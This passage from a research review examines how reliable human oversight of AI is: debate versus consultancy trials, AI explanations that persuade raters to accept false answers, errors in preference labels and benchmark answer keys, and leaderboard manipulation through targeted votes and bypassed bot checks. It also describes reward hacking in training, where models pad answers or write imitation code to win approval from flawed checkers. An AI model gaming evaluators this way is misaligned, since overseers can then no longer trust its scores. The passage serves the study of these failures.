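The gain in the Gemini study came from giving people the sentences on which the AI was least consistent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works more widely, using 1,886 questions that called for specialist knowledge, factual recall, reading long texts or spotting deception. More than 420 people from Prolific answered them, with three to five answers per question. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times.

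The researchers excluded one source of questions because the AI got nearly all of them right. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on about 15.5% of questions (0.311 × 0.499), so people tended to fail on the same questions as the AI.

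The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and people were right in another 8.9% of cases, so someone who always knew when to trust people over the AI could have reached 77.8%. The best practical rule, based on how confident the AI and the people were, reached 69.3%. That is about four more correct answers out of 952, too small a gain to distinguish from chance in this study. The AI was often as confident when wrong as when right, and on the deception questions its confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

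Xu and colleagues then tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. They showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions where the AI's first choice was right, which account for about two-thirds of the overall gain. Where the first choice was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

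Another method split each question into an average of nine smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on questions that required a search. It didn't change on the deception questions, where participants had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. The model had split these into questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none were about whether the AI was being deceptive. On graduate-level science questions from GPQA, accuracy fell by 42 points. Each of these figures comes from a small number of questions, so they are better evidence of where the method might work than of how much it helps.

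As in the GPQA tests, participants answered questions instead of grading finished answers, so the 8.9% figure doesn't measure how many AI errors a rater would catch. The questions in *Confirmation bias* are closer to rating because they have only two options, so choosing an answer after seeing the model's choice amounts to judging whether the model was right.

### Source passages and AI explanations

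Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 participants to mark answers as correct or incorrect. The answers were facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. For an article about a Scottish bird, for example, the false answer gave the location as Alberta, Canada.

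One group could read the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw only an AI's explanation of why the answer was correct. The groups did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in overall accuracy, but they made very different mistakes. The error rates below follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

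| What people saw | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

People who saw explanations missed about three times as many errors as those who saw passages. At these rates, explanations would give higher overall accuracy if fewer than about 26% of answers were wrong, because people who see them reject fewer correct answers. A developer who compared the two tools by overall accuracy on a fairly reliable model could therefore choose explanations, even though people miss more errors with them.

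This was a harsh test of explanations. The researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes objected. Participants believed that a different AI was checking whether each answer was correct. They also had no access to the article, so they couldn't check the explanation against it. A checker that tried to be accurate would mislead people less often, but when it was wrong, it might be just as persuasive.

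For short facts such as a location, the type of help made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, people with the whole article were most accurate, though their lead over the passages group wasn't statistically significant. Three paragraphs may leave out what a reader needs to judge a summary, and the passages group accepted fewer lists and summaries than the other groups did.

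### Citations in court files

An AI's verdict did help reviewers in a study of debt-collection cases, where the assistant also showed them the evidence. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, a US court can issue a default judgment in the company's favour. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles first spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant based on GPT-4.1 to help them. It finds relevant quotes and tables in a case file, confirms that they appear there, and then recommends whether each requirement is met. The reviewer can open the original page with the quote highlighted.

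The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the students had the assistant, and they were 26% faster on average. Averaged over seven requirements, the unaided students were right 88.4% of the time, the assistant alone 92.7%, and the students using it 93.7%. The researchers didn't establish that the one-point lead over the assistant alone was more than chance.

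The published figures also show that most of the gain in accuracy with the assistant came from fewer wrong rejections. Each group made 204 case reviews, in which 89 requirements were not met. Unaided students caught about 67 of these and wrongly rejected about 144 requirements that were met. Students with the assistant caught about 75 and wrongly rejected about 76. Marking every requirement as met would have matched the assisted students' 94% accuracy but caught none of the 89 unmet requirements.

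Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. In a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation where an unaided student had judged correctly, but they gained more from correct recommendations than they lost from wrong ones. The students had some legal background and had just trained for the task, so they were not typical lay raters. The unaided group had the same training, though, so training alone can't explain the difference between the two groups.

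### Debate with human judges

A citation helps only if the judge can tell that it settles the question. An AI could quote a document accurately but leave out the next paragraph, which says the opposite. Debate is meant to address this by giving a second AI a reason to point out what the first left out. The two AIs argue for different answers, each trying to persuade a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, argued that it would reward honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer and the judge asks it questions.

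Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested both methods with people in the AIs' place. Most of the 19 participants were competitive debaters. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters had read. Debaters could reveal short quotes from the story, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask for more rounds. The judge's score was

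log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. Raising p from 70% to 75% adds about 0.10, enough to justify one more round but not three.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the mistakes judges made after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52% of mistakes came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. As debaters and consultants become more skilled, the first kind of mistake should become less common and the second more common. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, however, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

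*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between AI models helped human judges more than consultancy did. The study used the same kind of stories and marked genuine quotes. The model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument and used the most persuasive. Human judges scored 88% after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories scored 89% on a similar set of questions. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If people respond the same way, the case for debate becomes stronger as models become more persuasive.

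The judges in these studies had no prior opinions about the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges who did have opinions about the subject, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued the cases with access to reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions. Sceptics also did better with debate than with consultancy, but the 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

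In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not change significantly after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

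These results are weaker than they look. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also started below 50%, the score expected from guessing on two-option questions. If some of its first answers were unlucky guesses, guessing again would have raised its score even without debate.

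Combining judges' votes helped more. When groups voted after reading a debate, their accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy further. Keeping only the most confident verdicts also raised accuracy. Among people who had read a debate, alone or before a group discussion, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall, but only 28% of the judges were that confident.

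### Why consultancy is easy to beat

In all four studies, the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 50%. Michael and colleagues chose this design because they wanted consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound truthful whether or not it is. Having equal numbers of right and wrong consultants also gives researchers enough cases of each to study, and it matches debate, where one of the two sides is always wrong.

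Most people consult models that are right more than half the time, and the data from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. Judges ended up with the correct answer in 84% of the sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of those with a wrong one. If a consultant is right with probability m and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy is

0.84m + 0.37(1 − m).

The calculation gives judges an accuracy of about 60% when the consultant is right half the time, as in the experiment, and about 79% when it is right 90% of the time. Once the consultant is right about 70% of the time, judges using consultancy would beat the 70.1% they reached with debate, but so would judges who accepted every answer without hearing any arguments. The calculation assumes that judges would treat a more reliable consultant the same way, but they would probably trust it more.

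A more demanding comparison is open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it considers correct. When *Confirmation bias* appeared, its researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a leading model. The trial by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because it also assigned the consultant's side. The two experiments in *Confirmation bias* used versions of open consultancy, and neither showing judges both arguments nor giving them research advice raised overall accuracy.

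However, overall accuracy can hide how well a method catches a model's errors. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, using weaker AI models as judges. They found no consistent difference in overall accuracy, but judges did better with debate when the model under review was wrong. The additional analysis in *Confirmation bias* found the same pattern in people who had seen arguments for both answers.

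### Conditions under which help has worked

AI help usually makes people more accurate than they were alone, but it rarely makes them clearly more accurate than the AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and Lojban, talking to GPT-3.5 | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Law, surgery and Lojban, with web research | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| Questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
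| Requirements in debt-collection files | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The court reviewers had the best result, and their task suited this kind of help. Finding a payment date in a 55-page file takes minutes, but confirming a highlighted date takes seconds. The quotes also came from the file, so students could reject a recommendation without knowing more than the assistant. The passages in the study by Irons and colleagues and the marked quotes in the debates about stories worked for a similar reason, since readers could check claims against them, whereas readers can judge an explanation without a source only by whether it sounds right.

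AI help also works better when people know something the AI doesn't. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were better at recognising everyday fraud and social manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. Such differences are useful only if someone can tell in advance which questions to give to people, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to this. The differences may also shrink as models learn more of what people know.

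Showing people the case against an answer seems to protect them from some of the AI's mistakes, whether an opposing debater makes that case or the same model does in a second argument. But the debates in the Gemini study didn't improve raters' accuracy.

The strongest debate results come from experiments that made judges non-experts by hiding a story from them. Anyone who read the story could have answered the questions, so a well-chosen quote could supply most of the information the judges lacked. A rater judging an answer about surgery may have every relevant page and still not know which one matters. Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no hidden text to quote from, debate didn't consistently help AI judges do better than answering directly. The trial by Carro and colleagues is the closest test of this situation with human judges, and its judges were right only 57.6% of the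 time after a debate.

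## Labels in use: preference data, public leaderboards and test answer keys

Developers rarely plant errors in the answers they send to raters, so they have no gold labels for most of their data. Researchers have audited some of these datasets by having other people or models judge the same answers. These audits count how often the judgments disagree, and someone then has to work out which judgments were wrong.

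### Agreement in preference data

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that its labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published the same year, reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If every comparison had one right choice, average accuracy could be at most about 86% in the first case and 82% in the second.

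A later dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each one. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Ties counted as a separate label, which makes agreement harder, but that is still a lot of disagreement between people the dataset's creators had screened for expertise. The creators had assumed that annotators within each group wouldn't vary.

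### An audit with eight reward models

Anthropic released its 2022 preference data as Anthropic-HH, and many researchers have since trained models on it. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked the dataset's labels against eight reward models that scored well on RewardBench, a public test of such models. For each pair of answers, they counted how many of the eight models scored the human's choice higher.

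| Reward models that agreed with the human | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

For about a quarter of the labels, most of the panel preferred the other answer. Some of these labels are clearly mistakes. One user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the human rater preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

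To find out why labels went wrong, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each row of the table and had three people judge every pair again. These annotators could say that both answers were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. The researchers sorted the problems into six causes:

- a clear mistake by the original rater
- a question that depends on personal taste, such as what to do on holiday
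- different criteria, for instance whether a direct answer is better than a follow-up question
- the same criteria with different thresholds for how bad a flaw is
- harmful advice in both answers
- false or irrelevant content in both answers

Clear mistakes accounted for 64% of the cases where all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label. These cases make up at most 7.1% of the dataset, so the mistakes confirmed this way amount to less than 5% of all labels. The estimate rests on at most 40 pairs. Where the new annotators disagreed with each other, clear mistakes explained only 2% of cases, while differing thresholds, criteria and tastes explained 94%. The "over 25%" in the study's abstract is therefore a poor estimate of how often the raters were wrong.

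Disagreement with a reward model doesn't prove a human wrong, even when the question has a right answer. Suppose a rater is right 75% of the time, the panel's verdict is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the rater is the one who is right is

(0.75 × 0.10) / (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 25%.

If the rater is also right 90% of the time, the chance is 50%. Eight models also provide less evidence than eight independent judgments would, because developers train reward models on similar data. Yeh and colleagues chose models that scored well at predicting human preferences, so the panel may share biases with raters in general, such as a bias toward long answers. In that case, the human and all eight models could prefer a false but appealing answer, and the audit would record the label as reliable.

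Reward models also have to choose one of the two answers. In the harmlessness data, the new annotators often said that both answers were bad, and in those cases neither a rater nor a model has a right choice. Yeh and colleagues recommend giving raters a "both are bad" option and asking them to recheck any label that every reward model rejects. The second suggestion is a good use of the reward models, because their disagreement only prompts a check and a person still decides.

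### Crowd votes and expert verdicts

Using experts instead of crowd workers changes many individual labels. In 2,885 MultiPref comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. Jha found that the experts' label differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these, and that the two pairs picked opposite winners on 9.2%. If a comparison with opposite winners had a right answer, one pair agreed on the wrong one. Comparisons where each pair agrees are probably easier than most, so the two groups may well differ more on the rest.

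MultiPref has no gold labels to confirm that the crowd workers were wrong. The experts may have noticed errors that the crowd workers missed, or they may have cared more about detail and less about tone. Two groups with a claim to expertise also disagreed on MT-Bench, where the test's authors and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 comparisons on which each group was unanimous.

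Crowd workers did well when they could see whether an answer worked. Visitors to the BigCodeArena platform compare two programs written by AI models and can run both before voting. *BigCodeArena* (2025) reports that two programmers with more than five years' experience judged 470 of these comparisons again without seeing the original votes. One agreed with the voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and the two programmers agreed with each other 83.2% of the time.

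Three agreement rates are enough for a rough estimate of accuracy. If the votes are choices between two options and mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, any two judges with accuracies p and q have an agreement rate A for which

2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Solving this for the three pairs gives an accuracy of about 91% for the original voters, and 87% and 94% for the two experts. By this estimate, the voters were about as accurate as the experts. These estimates would be too high if the voters and both experts tended to overlook the same faults, such as a security hole in a program that runs smoothly.

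Experts agree much less when they cannot test an answer by running it. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), researchers compared research ideas written by AI models and agreed on which was better overall only 56.8% of the time. Whether someone can test an answer seems to matter at least as much as who is judging it.

The choice of raters also affects how good an AI judge appears. Jha had three AI models judge a sample of MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed more with the crowd's majority label than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer could therefore report higher agreement between an AI judge and humans by hiring crowd workers instead of experts. Jha suggests the models may have picked up crowd workers' tastes from their training data, but hasn't tested this.

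### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is the best-known public leaderboard built on votes. A visitor types a question, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By October 2024 it had collected more than two million votes.

The ranking uses the same formula as reward models, known as the Bradley–Terry model, but gives a score to each AI model instead of each answer. The scores are chosen to make the actual votes most probable. A tie counts as one win and one loss for each model, and a decisive vote counts as two wins for the winner. A model expected to win 60% of its contests against another scores 0.41 higher, and one expected to win 51% scores 0.04 higher. The leaderboard then multiplies the scores by a constant and adds another to produce four-digit ratings, which doesn't change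 the order.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated the scores. They ran the same test on sports results.

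| Contest | Judge | Removals needed to change the leader | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Final score | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | Final score | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

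Removing two Chatbot Arena votes moved one version of GPT-4 past another into first place. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have the most influence because they differ most from what the scores predict. A loss by a model with a 95% chance of winning moves its score roughly twice as far as a loss in an even contest.

The two votes were the most influential the researchers could find, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that two versions of the same model were nearly tied. Removing 17 of more than 100,000 basketball results also changed the top team, even though nobody misjudges who won a game.

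Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust than Chatbot Arena because of its expert judges and its 80 carefully written questions. The expert judges can explain only a small part of the difference, because even with an AI model as the judge, changing the leader on MT-Bench took about 90 times as large a share of the votes as on Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench also compares only six models, so its leaders are less likely to be nearly tied.

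A stable ranking doesn't prove that the labels are good. Jha found that the MultiPref experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in the same order despite their disagreements over single answers, because most of those disagreements cancelled out. Changing the group of raters typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, which affects the ranking only if another model is that close. Jha estimates that such shifts would change the order of a six-model leaderboard 28% of the time, a ten-model one 86% of the time and a twenty-model one almost always.

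Neither test can detect a mistake that most voters share. If voters reliably preferred confident answers, whether true or false, the ranking could stay the same after thousands of votes were removed and still put the most confident model first. Detecting this bias would require gold labels for the answers themselves.

### Careless voters, hostile voters and the operator's defences

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated bad votes in a set of 55,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena. They first replaced some of the real votes with random ones to represent visitors who don't care. When 10% of the votes were random, one of three test models rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

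Random votes do less harm than it appears from those numbers. They pull every win rate towards 50%, so with 10% random votes a model that would have won 60% of its contests wins 59%. The order should stay much the same if there are enough votes. The model that rose five places with 10% random votes had fallen two places with 5%, which looks like chance. The three models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, and other models had similar scores.

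Hostile votes all shift a model's win rate in the same direction. If someone ensures that a model wins 10% of its contests regardless of its answers, a win rate of 50% becomes 55%. In the simulation, doing this raised the three models by four, seven and at least nine places.

The site hides model names, so a hostile voter has to recognise a model from its answers. Zhao and colleagues showed that a developer can do this by checking whether an answer consists mostly of words its own model would have been likely to produce. The method correctly identified 91% to 100% of the model's own answers, but also wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other models' answers to it. The researchers also got an automated program past the site's bot checks and submitted 100 votes, all ties to avoid distorting the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite another study in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million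 were enough to change the top of the ranking.

LMArena limits how many votes an internet address can cast in a day and looks for visitors whose votes differ from the usual pattern. Such filters work poorly against careless voters, whose votes look like those of honest people with unusual tastes. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. A filter that removed people for disagreeing with others would have removed these students too.

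The operator, LMArena, has replied in detail to a different criticism, that large companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. The best of many noisy scores is probably inflated by luck. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes come in. LMArena is an interested party, but its reasoning is sound because luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to new ones. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model has 2,000 new votes.

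In 2024, LMArena introduced a correction for style, which its blog post *Does Style Matter?* describes. The correction adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, estimates how much they sway voters, and ranks the models as if their answers had looked alike. This addresses the kind of bias that the padding experiments found. However, it can also penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and it does not help visitors notice that an answer is false.

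### Raters who ask a chatbot

Human labels are useful partly because they come from outside the model, so they are less useful if raters ask a chatbot what to say. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers they hired to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. The study covered only 44 workers and a writing task, so it can't establish how many raters use one.

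Using a language model to rate answers would be easier than using one to write them, and harder to detect, because a rater may submit only a click. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) includes a prompt, less than a page long, that tells a model to compare two answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and detail and return a verdict on a five-point scale. A rater who used a similar prompt would get a usable label in seconds.

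Suppose that raters and an AI judge are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and make independent mistakes. They will agree on 68% of answers. If 30% of the raters copy the AI's verdict, agreement between the AI and the raters rises to 78%, so the AI judge looks better although nobody has become more accurate. Agreement between two raters rises only from 68% to 71%, so a developer who monitors it might not notice the copying. The harm is greatest when raters consult the model whose answers they are judging, because it may repeat the mistakes they are checking for.

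### Wrong answers in expert answer keys

An answer key is a set of gold labels, and experts usually write it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) rechecked questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and estimated that 6.5% contained an error. More than half of the virology questions it checked contained an error.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a harder test of 2,500 questions, mostly from professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how a team led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it. The team accepted a question only if leading AI models failed to give the answer in the key. Experts then reviewed the question but didn't have to verify the full solution.

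This procedure favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. The makers logged about 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models were marked wrong on about 13,000 of them. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and nearly all of those were among the 13,000, they would make up about 16% of that group.

FutureHouse, a research organisation, used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) against published research. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

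HLE's makers arrived at lower figures. They hired students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full, and discussed each apparent error with the student and the question's author. After removing or revising the kinds of question that caused trouble, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions put the rate at about 18%, or 25% if a single reviewer's disagreement counted against an answer.

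The 18% and 25% figures differ only because they use different counting rules. The makers defend the stricter rule by noting that a lone reviewer can be wrong, and that in several cases one reviewer knew of evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that showed the answer was right. They add that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily look up. Both points are reasonable, but nobody else can confirm answers that rest on a contributor's own experience. An author who takes part in the discussion also has a reason to defend the question, so the lower figures may miss some errors.

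In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, checked the whole test. They used outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by their own experts. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed an ambiguous question or a faulty explanation, and the team marked questions as uncertain when it lacked the expertise to decide, so these counts don't mean that almost three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

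Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original question or answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain on the test, they make up very roughly a quarter of it. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because reviewers could see AI models' answers and, when in doubt, may have changed the answer key to match them.

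The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, half of its questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and it is one of the nine tests in the company's overall index of model ability.

Removing errors from a test's answer key becomes more important as models improve. Suppose 15 of every 100 answers in the key are wrong. At most 15 of the 95 answers marked wrong could be right for a weak model that scores 5%, compared with up to 15 of 25 for a strong model that scores 75%. Most of the strong model's apparent mistakes might therefore be errors by the experts who wrote the key.

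## What training on flawed labels does to a model

Training a model on wrong labels changes how it behaves, whereas testing it against a wrong answer key only makes its score wrong. The damage from training depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Random errors

Score a verdict of "right" as +1 and a verdict of "wrong" as −1, and suppose that raters flip each verdict with probability e, regardless of what the answer contains. The average label for a right answer is then

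(1 − e) × 1 + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e,

and for a wrong answer it is −(1 − 2e). Random errors shrink the gap between right and wrong answers by a factor of 1 − 2e, but right answers still score higher as long as e is below one half.

Suppose a model sometimes names the right drug for bladder cancer and sometimes a wrong one, and 1,000 raters judge each version. Perfect raters would give the right answer 1,000 approvals and the wrong one none. If raters flip 30% of their verdicts at random, the counts become about 700 and 300. The lead falls from 1,000 to 400, but training still favours the right drug. The main drawback is that developers need more labels to detect the weaker signal. If e is the share of verdicts that raters get wrong, developers need about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect a small difference in quality, or four times as many when raters are wrong a quarter of the time.

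Raters rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. If they accept a share a of wrong answers and reject a share b of right ones, the factor becomes 1 − a − b, which is the share of right answers they accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified mathematical model of training and found that wrong answers take over if the factor is negative but gradually disappear if it is positive, with random errors only slowing the process. A small model they trained on Python problems behaved as predicted. But the model must sometimes find the right answer by itself, because this kind of training only makes some of its existing answers more common.

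Several of the experiments with lay judges provide enough data to calculate the factor.

| Task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading general-knowledge answers with minor fabrications | 72% | 71% | 0.01 |
| Reading GPT-3's medical answers | 95% | 87% | 0.08 |
| Reading general-knowledge answers with major fabrications | 72% | 47% | 0.25 |
| Checking facts from an article with an AI's explanation | 98% | 60% | 0.38 |
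| Checking facts from an article with three passages | 84% | 19% | 0.65 |

The two groups who checked facts from an article had similar overall accuracy, but labels from the group that had passages would give a much stronger training signal. These figures are averages, though, and the calculation assumes that raters make mistakes at random.

### Systematic errors

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters label its answers correctly, except that they accept every answer longer than 500 words. At first, only 4% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones are that long, so raters mislabel just 2% of all answers. But they accept only half of the shorter answers, so the model can raise its approval rate from 52% to 100% by writing more, without learning anything about the subject. Once every answer is long, half of the labels are wrong, and right answers earn no more reward than wrong ones.

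Hiring more raters with the same bias wouldn't help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that checking whether raters agree doesn't remove a bias they share.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how different errors in scoring answers affect training. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores each answer instead of a reward model. They started with a perfect checker and added errors to it. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. A checker that rejected right answers in one common format had much the same effect, because the models switched to another format.

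False acceptances did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-acceptance rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps, and the model's accuracy stopped improving. Accepting any answer that contained "Certainly" also kept accuracy below its normal level. When the checker accepted any answer that contained "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the model started writing imitation code with an arbitrary result.

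The checker's initial error rate didn't predict which of these outcomes would occur. One lopsided pattern of near misses around the true total caused a collapse, while a symmetrical version with more errors only stopped progress early. Real raters don't follow such rigid rules, but the experiment shows why a low error rate before training is only weak evidence that training will go well.

### How much error training can absorb

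Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how random errors in test results affect training on programming problems. They reversed every test result in a random share of the groups of attempts at the same problem. With error rates of up to 20%, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the 89% that the model reached with correct results. At 30% it was two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The study had only 90 test problems, and the margin of error at the 20% rate includes a loss of almost three points.

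They also replaced the software tests with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The model's best score was 90% with real tests, 87% with the larger judge and 70% with the smaller one. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the smaller judge's accepted programs were wrong. The smaller judge's approval kept rising while the model's real performance fell. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

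Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up. But developers often collect a human label once and reuse it, so a rater's mistake can be repeated every time the question is used. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the effect of such errors in a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples and corrected 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

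Zhu and Kang also re-examined a claim that models can learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the earlier dataset were right. With these removed, training on wrong answers gave 9% lower accuracy on a standard mathematics test than training on right ones, and worked about as well as rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format.

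### Evaluators' mistakes before and after RLHF

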